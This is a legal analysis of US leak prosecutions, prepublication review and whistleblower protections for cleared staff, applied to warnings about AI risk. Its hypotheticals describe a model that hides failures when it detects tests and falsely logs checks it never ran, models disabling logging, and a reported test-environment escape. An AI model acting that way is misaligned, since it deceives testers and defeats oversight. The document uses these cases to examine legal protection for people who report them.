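If the engineer were tried, these rules would keep much of the story from the jury. The engineer would want to testify that the flaw was dangerous and that the manager ignored a memo about it, but a judge would probably exclude both points as irrelevant. The engineer could argue that the leaked report gave an adversary nothing useful, but proving this might require comparing the report with other secret tests, which the jury might see only in summary. The defence would also need expert witnesses with clearances, and the people who know such a system best are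 likely to work for the same program.

### Charges and sentences

Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, went to trial on charges of telling the reporter James Risen about an operation to pass flawed nuclear designs to Iran. Sterling had earlier raised concerns about the operation with Senate Intelligence Committee staff. Risen refused to identify any source, and the evidence was largely records of contact between the two men. In 2015 a jury convicted Sterling on nine counts, most of them under the Espionage Act, and Judge Brinkema sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

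In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed the news site *The Intercept* a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. She pleaded guilty to one count under section 793 and in 2018 was sentenced to 63 months in prison, which prosecutors described as the longest federal sentence for a leak to the media. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents about drone strikes that he believed were killing innocent people. He pleaded guilty to one Espionage Act count and in 2021 was sentenced to 45 months.

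Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of documents on surveillance. In 2013 prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and with offences under sections 793(d) and 798. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. He has not been tried, because he went to Russia. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the mass collection of Americans' phone records that Snowden had revealed. That ruling would not provide a defence, because neither section makes an exception for information about unlawful programs.

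These cases do not support Wilkinson's prediction very well. Hale's documents concerned killings that embarrassed the government, and no public outcry prevented his prosecution. However, the sentences were well below ten years. An engineer who leaked one classified AI test report could reasonably fear several years in prison, though so few cases exist that any forecast is rough.

Most leakers never face charges, but nobody can reliably estimate the share, because the government fails to notice some leaks and chooses not to report others. In partial figures given to Congress, the FBI reported that from 2005 to 2009 agencies referred 183 leaks to the Justice Department, and that the FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects. According to Russell, prosecutions are few because leakers cover their tracks and because a public trial can reveal further secrets. Leakers from a small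 program are easier to identify. If only thirty people have seen a test result that appears in a newspaper, investigators can begin with those thirty.

The government has recently made leakers easier to pursue. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a Biden administration policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing journalists' records to find their sources. On October 23, 2026, the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) announced a case against Ian Brinksman, a systems developer for a company that works for the CIA. According to Gosztola's *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (2026), Brinksman is accused of opening at least five classified reports and sharing details with the journalist Aída Chávez, whose articles covered Israel and the war with Iran. No court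 has yet ruled on the charge.

Prosecutors allege that Brinksman repeatedly opened reports unrelated to the job, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). An AI engineer who searched other projects' files for a fault found in their own project could leave a similar access record, even if the engineer only wanted to write a better internal memo.

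Prosecutors have ten years to bring a charge under section 793, so former officials remain at risk long after a disclosure. Law360's *DOJ Tries For Third Case Against Comey, Alleging Doc Leak* reports a complaint that accuses James Comey, the former FBI director, of disclosing national defence information in 2016. The Trump administration had already brought two other criminal cases against Comey, so critics may reasonably ask whether it is choosing its targets for political reasons. Section 793 is broad and seldom used, which leaves prosecutors plenty of room to do so.

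Spying is a separate and more serious offence. *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (Cullum, 2026) reports that Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to transmitting national defence information to a foreign government. The FBI had arrested him after a dead drop, which means leaving material in a hiding place for someone else to collect.

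### Losing the money from a book

A former employee can lose a civil case without revealing any secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writing about the agency for review, but he published a book about its work in South Vietnam without doing so. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still placed his profits in a constructive trust, which meant he had to hand them to the government. The Court treated the agreement as a reasonable way to protect secrets.

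The government used the same remedy against Snowden, who had published a memoir in 2019 without submitting it for review. A federal court awarded the government more than $5 million from the book and paid speeches, which it could collect without a criminal trial and without persuading a jury that any passage was harmful.

Five former officials later challenged the whole system of prepublication review. Niemeyer (2021), in *Edgar v. Haines*, set out the rules of the four agencies they sued:

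| Agency | What former staff must submit | Time for review |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything for the public, written or spoken, that mentions the CIA, or intelligence on a subject where the author had classified access | 30 days as a general rule |
| Department of Defense | Official department information on military matters, national security or subjects of significant concern to the department | Authors should allow 10 working days for an article and 30 for a book |
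| NSA | Material that may contain information the agency has not approved for release | 25-day goal |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Any publication that discusses the office, the intelligence community or national security | 30 days, as resources allow |

None of these time limits is a firm deadline, and the plaintiffs had often waited much longer. The CIA took eleven months to review Melvin Goodman's book *Whistleblower at the CIA*. Richard Immerman waited about six months for a decision on a history of the agency, then appealed, and eventually published roughly 80% of what reviewers had first deleted. Timothy Edgar accepted deletions that seemed unjustified to avoid delaying a book or spoiling relations with the reviewers. These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, which the court did not test, but Immerman's successful appeal is fairly good evidence that reviewers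 sometimes delete too much.

The former officials lost. Niemeyer, writing for all three judges, held that they had given up much of their right to object when they voluntarily signed the agreements. The judges also found the rules reasonable. They compared review to a funnel, wide at the top because writers must submit anything that might contain a secret, and narrow at the bottom because reviewers remove only what does. This comparison leaves out delay and self-censorship. Mark Fallon, another plaintiff, had turned down offers to write articles because of possible delays. The judges had accepted that the rules could deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, when they ruled that the plaintiffs could sue.

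The Reporters Committee notes in *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)* that the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court in November 2021 to take the case. The Court declined in 2022. Because the plaintiffs had challenged the rules as a whole, the decision does not stop an author from suing over particular deletions or an unusually long delay.

### Publishing a general warning about AI

Suppose a researcher leaves a secret AI program and writes an article arguing that advanced models sometimes deceive their testers and that governments are deploying them too fast. The article relies on published studies and doesn't discuss the researcher's own work. Publishing it is not a crime if it contains no protected information, but the researcher may still need permission.

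Whether a former employee must submit an article about AI risk and national security for review before publishing it depends on the agency they worked for. A former ODNI employee would have to submit it because it discusses national security. A former CIA employee would have to submit it if it mentioned the agency, or intelligence work on a subject on which the author had access to classified information. The Defense Department's rule applies to official information, so an article based entirely on public research might fall outside it. A former NSA employee could publish without review if there was no doubt that everything in the article was unclassified and approved for release. Anyone who signed Form 4414 must also submit writing that describes activities related to compartmented intelligence.

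Cautious authors will submit their articles for review anyway, and reviewers may then object to things that seem harmless. For example, the sentence "I left because I had seen these problems myself" reveals no technical detail, but it confirms that a secret program has a deceptive model. Review may therefore leave the general argument intact but remove the reason to take it more seriously than an outsider's opinion.

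A month's delay could make an article about next week's vote in Congress useless, though it may not matter for a book. The author could publish without permission, and if nobody paid for the article, a court would have no profits to seize. But the author might lose a clearance and with it any chance of further government work. An author who misjudged what was secret could also face prosecution.

### Findings that nobody has classified

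It is unclear whether an unclassified finding about AI safety could count as national defence information. Section 793 does not require classification, and Phillips wrote in the Morison case that a Secret stamp is evidence of potential damage, not proof of it. By the same logic, a document without a stamp is not necessarily harmless. An unmarked note showing how to make a military targeting model misidentify vehicles would seem to meet the test of potential damage easily.

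Prosecutors would have more trouble with the rest of the offence. They would have to show that the government had held the finding closely, which would be hard if a commercial lab had made it and shared it freely among its staff. They would also have to show that the recipient was "not entitled" to it. In Morison's case, Russell used the classification rules to make the meaning of that phrase clear. If the finding were unclassified, a defendant could argue that no rule determined who was allowed to receive it. These arguments remain largely untested because the leading leak prosecutions all concerned classified material.

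The risk is therefore probably low for a lab employee without a clearance who describes a safety problem in a commercial model. It is higher for a cleared engineer who has written unmarked notes about a military system, because the agency controls the information and the engineer knows how the agency treats similar material. The engineer could ask a classification officer to find out whether the notes are classified, but the officer might respond by classifying them.

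Section 798 raises a similar doubt about the AI-assisted code-breaking that the NSA wants to control. The section covers information about the government's own ciphers that an agency has "specifically designated" for restricted circulation. Unlike the Obama administration's order, it does not expressly require the government to own the information. If a lab discovered a weakness in a cipher that both banks and federal agencies use, the NSA might try to designate the finding as secret. A researcher prosecuted for then publishing it could argue that the agency had no power to classify private mathematics, but would face up to ten years in prison if that defense failed.

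## Which official channels are open to a cleared person?

The law allows a cleared person to report a danger only to certain recipients. Both the permitted recipients and the protection against retaliation depend on who employs the person. An employer may not punish someone for making a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets certain legal conditions.

An engineer might find that a model for planning air force supply flights records safety checks it has not run. The engineer could be a civil servant, a military officer or an employee of the company that built the model. All three could report the problem, but they would report it to different people and have different chances of getting their job back if they lost it for reporting.

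| Employee | Who may receive a classified report | Law against retaliation | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant outside the intelligence agencies | Office of Special Counsel, inspector general, official named by the agency head; Congress within limits | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Office of Special Counsel, Merit Systems Protection Board, then the courts |
| Defense Department civilian outside its intelligence agencies | As above, including the department's inspector general | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | As above |
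| Member of the armed forces | Chain of command, inspector general, member of Congress, if entitled to the information | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Military inspectors general, service secretaries and records boards |
| Intelligence agency employee | Supervisors, inspectors general, Director of National Intelligence, congressional intelligence committees | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | The President, through executive branch procedures |
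| Energy Department laboratory employee on defence work | The department's inspector general, Congress | 10 U.S.C. 6242 | The department's Office of Hearings and Appeals |
| Contractor's employee, Defense Department work | Inspector general, contract officials, Congress and others, if entitled to the information | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Inspector general, agency head, then a federal court |
| Contractor's employee, civilian agency work | As above | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | As above |
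| Contractor's employee, work for a major intelligence agency | As for intelligence staff, plus managers at the contractor | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | As for intelligence staff |

### Civil servants and military personnel

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civilian employees, including Defense Department civilians outside its intelligence agencies. Under its main rules, in section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, managers may not punish an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of illegality, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, serious waste of public money or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". How well a warning about an AI model fits these categories is a separate question. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could share it, so an engineer can be wrong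 and still have protection.

The Act protects disclosures to anyone, including the press, unless a statute specifically prohibits them or an executive order requires secrecy. It therefore never protects a civil servant who gives classified test records to a reporter. A civil servant who takes the same records to an inspector general, an official the agency head has designated, or the Office of Special Counsel does not lose protection because the records are classified.

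The Office of Special Counsel is an independent agency that investigates reprisals against federal employees and takes confidential disclosures, according to U.S. Navy guidance. It can bring a case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment disputes, and employees can appeal the board's decisions to a federal court.

Reports to Congress have tighter limits. The Act protects a classified report only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods. This wording is awkward because agency heads rarely classify documents themselves. If a junior official classified an engineer's test report as Secret, the engineer could argue that the official acted for the agency head, but would be safer starting with the inspector general.

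The Act also protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. If air force rules required someone to certify that the safety checks had taken place, the engineer could refuse to sign a false certificate.

The Act does not apply to the FBI, the CIA, the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), or the three Defense Department agencies that handle military intelligence, mapping and spy satellites. The President can also exclude any agency or unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The President must do this before the agency punishes the employee, but not necessarily before the employee reports a problem. Read literally, the Act could therefore cover an employee who reports a problem, then stop covering them before they are dismissed for it.

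Where the government puts a secret AI program would thus determine much of its staff's legal protection. The Act would cover engineers in an air force logistics office but not engineers doing identical work at the NSA.

A separate law, section 1034 of title 10, protects military personnel when they lawfully communicate with members of Congress or inspectors general, or report up the chain of command. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2018), it also covers service members assigned to intelligence agencies, whom the main intelligence whistleblower act does not explicitly mention.

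### Information that only a regulation protects

Much of what AI staff write will be unclassified but still restricted under agency rules. The leading case on such restrictions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals about a possible al Qaeda plot to hijack passenger flights. A few days later it cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. Robert MacLean, a marshal based there, asked a supervisor why and learned that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him that nothing could be done. MacLean then told a reporter. Several members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and the TSA reversed them within 24 hours of the story.

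The TSA later discovered that MacLean was the source and fired him in 2006 for revealing "sensitive security information", an unclassified category that the agency's own regulations barred staff from disclosing. The government argued that the Whistleblower Protection Act did not protect him because his disclosure was "specifically prohibited by law".

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that "law" here means a statute. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence, so its use of "law" alone looked deliberate. Roberts also reasoned that if regulations counted, an agency could escape the Act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. A statute required the TSA to issue rules prohibiting disclosures that the agency decided would harm transport security, but the majority concluded that the prohibition came from the agency's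 decision, not from Congress.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kennedy, agreed that a regulation is not a law in this sense but thought Congress itself had ordered this prohibition. She warned that the ruling left critical information "to the whims of individual employees". The government had similarly argued that most of the TSA's 60,000 staff do not have all the information behind a security decision. Roberts called the concern legitimate but left it to Congress or the President, who could bar such disclosures by executive order.

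The ruling does not help anyone who discloses classified information, because the Act separately excludes secrets protected by executive order. Nor would it help someone who discloses Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act itself forbids that. But an air force civilian who told a reporter about an unclassified test report, restricted only by a department regulation, would have a good argument against dismissal if the report showed a real danger. The ruling concerns employment, so a prosecutor could still argue that the report was national defence information.

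### The urgent concern procedure

Congress passed the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act in 1998 for intelligence staff whom the 1989 Act leaves out. It lets them report an "urgent concern", a category of serious complaint, to Congress through an inspector general. Despite its name, the 1998 Act did not itself ban retaliation.

Congress has amended the procedure several times. The current rules for the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who sits within ODNI, are in section 3033 of title 50, the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*. They work as follows:

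1. The employee gives the inspector general a written complaint. If writing is not feasible, the inspector general must make a written record of what the employee says.
2. The employee confirms to the inspector general that they intend to report the matter to Congress.
3. The inspector general has 14 calendar days from that confirmation to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends the decision and the complaint to the Director of National Intelligence.
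4. The Director has 7 calendar days to forward them to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.

If an engineer confirmed on June 3, the inspector general would have to decide by June 16. If the complaint reached the Director on June 16, the committees should have it by June 23. The inspector general must also tell the engineer about each step within three days. Contractors' employees can use the procedure, and so can former employees if the complaint is about their time in the job.

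Until December 2024, the 14 days ran from the day the inspector general received the complaint. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives this older rule. An engineer who relied on it could wait two weeks without the 14-day period ever having started. However, the new rule lets an employee hear what an inspector general thinks before deciding whether to involve Congress.

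If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the intelligence committees directly. The employee must first send the Director, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees. The employee must then obtain and follow the Director's instructions on how to make contact securely. The statute sets no deadline for these instructions, so a Director could delay a complaint by being slow to give them.

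The law also doesn't expressly let an employee go directly to the committees when the inspector general finds a complaint credible but the Director never forwards it. The employee can still tell any member or staff member of the committees that they made a complaint, and when. This reveals none of the complaint's contents but lets the committee ask the Director for it.

Employees cannot ask a court to review what the Director or inspector general does under this procedure. However, in 2022 Congress gave the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, so the Director can no longer block a complaint by disputing that it qualifies.

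Other inspectors general follow a parallel procedure, set out in the U.S. Code section *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*. The NSA's inspector general handles complaints from NSA staff on behalf of the Defense Department's inspector general. The 2021 text of the U.S. Code gave the NSA's office seven days to pass an urgent concern to the Defense Department's office, and this extra step could lengthen the process.

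### What an inspector general can see

Section 3033 gives the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community direct access to records about the programs that office oversees, and compartmentation alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse that access. This could help the two engineers in separate programs who each see a model switch off a logging tool but cannot discuss it with each other. If both reported it to that office, its investigators could notice the pattern.

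The 2024 amendments also let people disclose classified information to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community even if they lack the right clearance for it. The law treats the disclosure as authorised if they otherwise follow security procedures, so they still may not take documents home or send them over an unsecured network.

The office is not fully independent of the agencies it investigates. The Director has general supervision over the inspector general and can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. The President alone can remove the inspector general and must send the committees detailed reasons 30 days beforehand. Colleagues in a small program may guess who complained, even though the office must keep a complainant's identity confidential unless disclosure is unavoidable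 in the investigation or is made to a Justice Department official deciding whether to prosecute.

### Protection for intelligence staff

The ban on retaliation came later than the reporting procedure. President Obama introduced a ban in October 2012 through Presidential Policy Directive 19 (central rule quoted by Harrington in Corporate Compliance Insights). Congress put a similar ban into statute in 2014 (50 U.S.C. § 3234, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*) and extended it to contractors' employees in 2018.

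Section 3234 protects lawful disclosures to recipients including supervisors in the employee's chain of command, the head of the agency, the relevant inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, and the intelligence committees and their members. A report can qualify even if the employee made it orally or as part of normal duties. This matters for AI testers, whose warnings will often begin as routine reports to a manager.

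Section 3234 lists the intelligence committees as recipients, but the word "lawful" leaves serious doubt about whether an engineer could safely take classified test results straight to a senator on one of them. The urgent concern procedure allows direct contact only on certain conditions. The government could argue that skipping them makes the disclosure unlawful, and the section does not settle the point. A cautious engineer would complete the procedure first, even if it took several weeks.

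Enforcement is weaker than for other civil servants. The statute requires the President to provide for enforcement, following civil service procedures as far as possible, but does not give employees a right to sue. Unlike the Whistleblower Protection Act, it does not protect someone who refuses an unlawful order. The protection also lapses if an agency head uses special powers to dismiss the employee in the national interest and notifies the intelligence committees within 30 days. Losing a clearance can end a career as effectively as dismissal, and separate rules cover it.

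### Energy Department laboratories

Companies and universities run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories under contract, so most of the scientists there work for contractors. The *Whistleblower protection program* (10 U.S.C. § 6242) covers both contractor employees and department staff who work on the department's defence activities.

This program expressly protects disclosures of classified information to the department's inspector general and to Congress. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is direct and specific evidence of illegality, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority or a false statement to Congress. The employee must also follow the security steps in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures Under Section 3164* (2001), which apply independently of limits in the Whistleblower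 Protection Act. A weapons scientist who found that an AI agent had corrupted warhead data would therefore have a clearer path to Congress than an NSA engineer with a similar finding.

Laboratory staff outside defence work can use more general programs. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Worker Safety and Health Concerns* lists an Employee Concerns Program that accepts any concern, including ones about safety or management, and a separate program for contractor employees' complaints of reprisal. A researcher training a fusion model for the Genesis Mission would probably start with one of these programs.

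### Contractors

A cleared contractor is a private company, or its employee, approved to work with classified information. Outside intelligence work, two similar laws protect contractors' employees who report problems. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code applies to work for the Defense Department and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 to work for most other agencies.

Both laws protect reports to:

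- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress
- an official who oversees the contract
- law enforcement, a court or a grand jury
- a manager at the company who is responsible for dealing with misconduct

The list does not include the press. The air force civilian who told a reporter about an unclassified test report might have a defence under *MacLean*, but a contractor's employee who did the same would have none under these laws. Being on the list also does not by itself authorise someone to receive classified information. Section 4712 expressly creates no new right to disclose it, and the same caution makes sense under section 4701.

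The remedies are stronger than those for intelligence staff. An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay back wages and legal costs. If the agency head denies relief, or hasn't issued an order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can usually sue the company before a jury. Employees cannot waive these rights, even by signing an AI company's nondisclosure agreement.

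Neither law applies to the intelligence community. Both laws also exclude a report by an intelligence contractor's employee if it concerns the activity of an intelligence agency, or if the employee discovered the problem while providing services to an intelligence agency.

### An AI company's engineer on a classified contract

Suppose an engineer works for an AI company that supplies the same model to several parts of the government. While working on an Air Force logistics contract, the engineer finds false safety records and reports them to the Defense Department's inspector general. Section 4701 applies, and if the company fires the engineer, a jury may eventually hear the case.

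Section 4701, however, defines a contractor as someone "awarded a contract with an agency". The Defense Department often buys prototypes, including AI, through "other transaction" agreements, which procurement law treats differently from ordinary contracts. A company could argue that an employee working only under such an agreement is not a contractor's employee. The engineer could reasonably reply that Congress meant the law to protect people doing paid work for the department, but should find out which kind of agreement the company signed.

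If the engineer finds the fault while supporting the NSA, section 4701 does not apply, even though the fault also affects air force flights. Section 3234 protects a report to the NSA's inspector general or to a responsible manager at the company, but the engineer would have to rely on the executive branch to enforce that protection.

Contractors for a smaller intelligence office could have less protection. Sections 4701 and 4712 exclude contractors for the whole intelligence community, which includes the intelligence arms of the armed services and of several civilian departments. Section 3234 covers contractors only for six named agencies, including the CIA and NSA, and for units the President has designated. A contractor's engineer supporting an air force intelligence unit that the President had not designated might therefore not be protected by any of the three laws. The engineer could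 still use the urgent concern procedure, and section 3033 forbids officials to punish someone for complaining to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, but that section does not allow the engineer to sue the company.

A colleague who has no clearance and does no government work may be better protected. Both contractor laws cover "an employee of a contractor", and neither expressly requires that a report of a danger to public health or safety relate to the contract. Read literally, they would protect a researcher who warned Congress about a dangerous commercial model, as long as the company also held a suitable federal contract. A court might read them more narrowly, because Congress was mainly concerned with how contractors spend public money.

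## Does a warning about AI risk count as a protected disclosure?

To be protected, a cleared person must report the right kind of problem as well as choose the right recipient. Congress wrote the whistleblower laws largely with fraud, waste and broken rules in mind, but AI staff often warn about harm that has never happened and would come from lawful work. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal.

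The Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of five kinds of problem:

| Category | Usual meaning | Fit with warnings about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of a law, rule or regulation | A breach that has happened or is imminent | Good, but only if a binding rule covers the model or its tests |
| Gross mismanagement | For a lawful policy, an error so clear that reasonable people could not debate it | Poor, because experts disagree about how much AI risk is acceptable |
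| Gross waste of funds | Spending far out of proportion to the expected benefit | Suits a model that is useless better than one that is dangerous |
| Abuse of authority | Arbitrary use of power that harms someone's rights or benefits the official | Suits threats against a tester better than the danger itself |
| Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A serious and well-defined harm that has happened or is likely soon | Good for a documented fault, poor for a general forecast |

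### Hypothetical: the model that passed its tests

A researcher is testing an AI model that will go onto a classified network in three weeks to read sensor reports and pass on warnings of missile attacks on overseas bases. The model has passed every official test. The researcher disguises 200 tests as ordinary work. In nine of them, the model marks a report as harmless without analysing it and writes in its log that it ran every check. The researcher concludes that the model hides this behaviour when it detects a test.

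The program manager reads the results, decides that the bases need the model anyway, and tells the researcher to sign the approval form. The form records a recommendation and does not certify any facts, and no rule requires further testing. The researcher sends the results to the proper inspector general, and the manager demotes the researcher in response.

The report to the inspector general makes two claims, which the law treats quite differently. The first is that this model will miss attacks and people at the bases may die. The second is that a model that conceals its behaviour from testers could lead to a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

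### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force had too few officers to protect the public properly. The Interior Department dismissed her the following year. The Merit Systems Protection Board found that she had made no protected disclosure, because reasonable people could disagree about police funding.

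In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears many civil service cases, rejected that reasoning and held that the Board had confused danger with gross mismanagement. A policy can be lawful and open to debate and still endanger people. The court named three factors that help show whether a danger is substantial and specific. The likelihood and timing of the harm affect how specific the danger is, and the nature of the harm affects how substantial it is.

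The court also quoted an example from a 1978 Senate report. In the example, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment is not. A complaint that the government is deploying AI too fast resembles the EPA employee's complaint, while the researcher's test results are closer to the engineer's report.

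The case returned to the Federal Circuit two years later as *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), and one of her statements was enough to win protection. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. This identified a serious harm and its cause, and the harm was already happening. Her disclosure of a budget request described no danger and was not protected. The judges observed that employees who had won protection had shown either past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm".

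JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011) reports that in January 2011 the Board ordered the department to reinstate Chambers, more than six years after her dismissal.

### Likelihood, timing and loss of control

The main obstacle for a warning about loss of control is that the Act does not protect warnings about harm that could happen only under "speculative or improbable conditions". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that powerful AI could cause irreversible harm without proper safeguards, but that experts disagree on the probability. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise finds little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to control systems more intelligent than humans. The researcher could not defend any estimate of the chance that this one model leads to a catastrophe.

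Expert disagreement does not defeat the claim by itself, since the researcher's belief need only be reasonable. Chambers's expertise in public safety counted in her favour, and an AI tester's should too. Real incidents also help. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A researcher who cited it would be relying on an actual event as well as predictions, though a single escape falls far short of a permanent loss of control.

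The claim about missed attacks is much easier to support. If the model handles real reports as it handled the disguised tests, it will dismiss four or five in every hundred without analysing them. The manager may reply that simulated reports are a poor guide to real ones, but the test results still give the researcher some evidence for the claim.

The claim that the model could miss an attack is also stronger on timing, because this could happen on the model's first day of work, three weeks away. Loss of control has no predicted date, and the court gives much less weight to harm that is likely only in the distant future. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that AI abilities may improve in sudden jumps, so that risks emerge with little notice. If so, a danger could be close without anyone being able to predict when it will arrive. That is a good reason to listen to the researcher, but it makes the warning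 less specific in the legal sense.

### The nature of the harm

A warning about loss of control is strongest on the remaining factor, the severity of the harm. Hastings-Woodhouse describes loss of control as irreversible and likely catastrophic, which would make it about as substantial as a danger can be. But the Act also requires the danger to be specific.

*Chambers* leaves open whether extreme harm can compensate for low probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths means an average of a thousand deaths, which an economist would take seriously. The researcher's lawyer could argue that the court set out factors to weigh together, so a graver harm should need less proof of likelihood. The government would answer that almost any technology can cause a catastrophe if someone imagines a long enough chain of failures. The government seems more likely to win unless the researcher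 can describe each step in the chain and provide evidence for it.

The category also covers only danger to "public health or safety", and a model that leaked secret files might do immense damage to national security without injuring anyone. But danger to soldiers and agency staff does count. The 2010 opinion cites a Board decision protecting an army body armour designer who had warned that real mines were far more powerful than those the armour had to withstand. The researcher should therefore describe the danger to the people at the bases as well as the value of the lost intelligence.

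### The exclusions for policy disagreements

In 2012 Congress strengthened the Whistleblower Protection Act, after the U.S. Senate (2012) had criticized the Federal Circuit in a report for defining protected disclosures too narrowly. But the Act excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority". The Justice Department has pointed out that this exclusion also applies to reports to an inspector general.

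Despite the exclusion, a communication about a policy decision counts as a protected disclosure if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals one of the problems in the table above. The researcher can therefore criticise the decision to deploy the model, as long as the criticism contains evidence of a substantial and specific danger.

The urgent concern procedure for intelligence staff has a stricter exclusion. The U.S. Code defines an urgent concern to include a "serious or flagrant problem" or deficiency in an intelligence activity, but it excludes differences of opinion on public policy, with no exception for dangerous policies. The researcher would have to persuade the inspector general that the complaint is about a faulty system, not a disagreement about whether to use it.

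### Would the complaint survive?

The researcher's best argument is that the complaint reports a fact about one model. The researcher may also disagree with the manager's decision, but under *Chambers* a disclosure of danger still counts even if it comes with a disagreement about policy. The body armour case is a close parallel, because there too the official tests were easier than real conditions.

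The Federal Circuit's *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Bd* (2008) also supports treating a warning about AI risk as a protected disclosure. Julie Johnston was a safety manager in the Energy Department office that transports nuclear weapons. She objected to a proposed policy that would hand safety reviews to staff she considered poorly trained. She described training exercises with live fire and explosives, often in bad weather, and cited earlier accidents. The Board dismissed her case, but the court sent it back. According to Courthouse News, Judge Mayer wrote that there were "few areas more fraught with potential peril to public safety". A judge might say something similar about missile warnings.

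*Johnston* proves less than it may seem to, however, because an employee needs only non-frivolous allegations to get a hearing. Johnston still had to prove her case afterwards.

The government's best argument is that the manager knew everything the researcher knew and made a lawful choice. Deploying any system means accepting some risk in return for some benefit, and the bases may be less safe without the model. If the Act protected everyone who lost such an argument, managers could hardly make decisions. The government can also point out that nobody has yet been hurt.

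The Federal Circuit's *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017) supports this view. Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the government's nuclear security agency, told a supervisor that the country needed a new satellite sensor for detecting nuclear explosions. The supervisor considered ending the funding. When Standley later failed to get a promotion, he alleged reprisal. The court called his complaint a policy dispute because several agencies shared discretion over the sensor. It also accepted the Board's finding that he had not quantified the harm or its likelihood, or shown that it was "more than a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future".

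Standley's warning involved nuclear explosions, so grave consequences alone were not enough. But the decision is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later panels, and Standley, who represented himself, did not challenge the finding on likelihood. The researcher also has a measured failure rate, a particular model and a deployment date, all of which Standley lacked. The claim about missed attacks would therefore probably survive, but the claim about loss of control would probably fail on its own, even though it concerns the greater danger.

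### The same report from four employees

A **Defense Department civilian** outside the intelligence agencies has the clearest case. The Whistleblower Protection Act applies, and the report on missed attacks probably qualifies as a protected disclosure. If the report contributed to the demotion, the department must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted the researcher anyway.

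Refusing to sign is riskier than reporting. Signing this form breaks no law, rule or regulation, so the Act does not protect a refusal. The manager could discipline the researcher for refusing, although not as a pretext for punishing the report. In Chambers's case, the court upheld a separate charge that she had failed to follow a supervisor's instructions.

An **NSA employee** has broader protection on paper. Section 3234 of the U.S. Code protects reports of "mismanagement" even if it isn't gross, and does not exclude reports about policy decisions. The researcher could argue that relying on tests the model can recognise is bad management, even if some reasonable people would defend it. But the executive branch, not a court, decides whether that argument succeeds.

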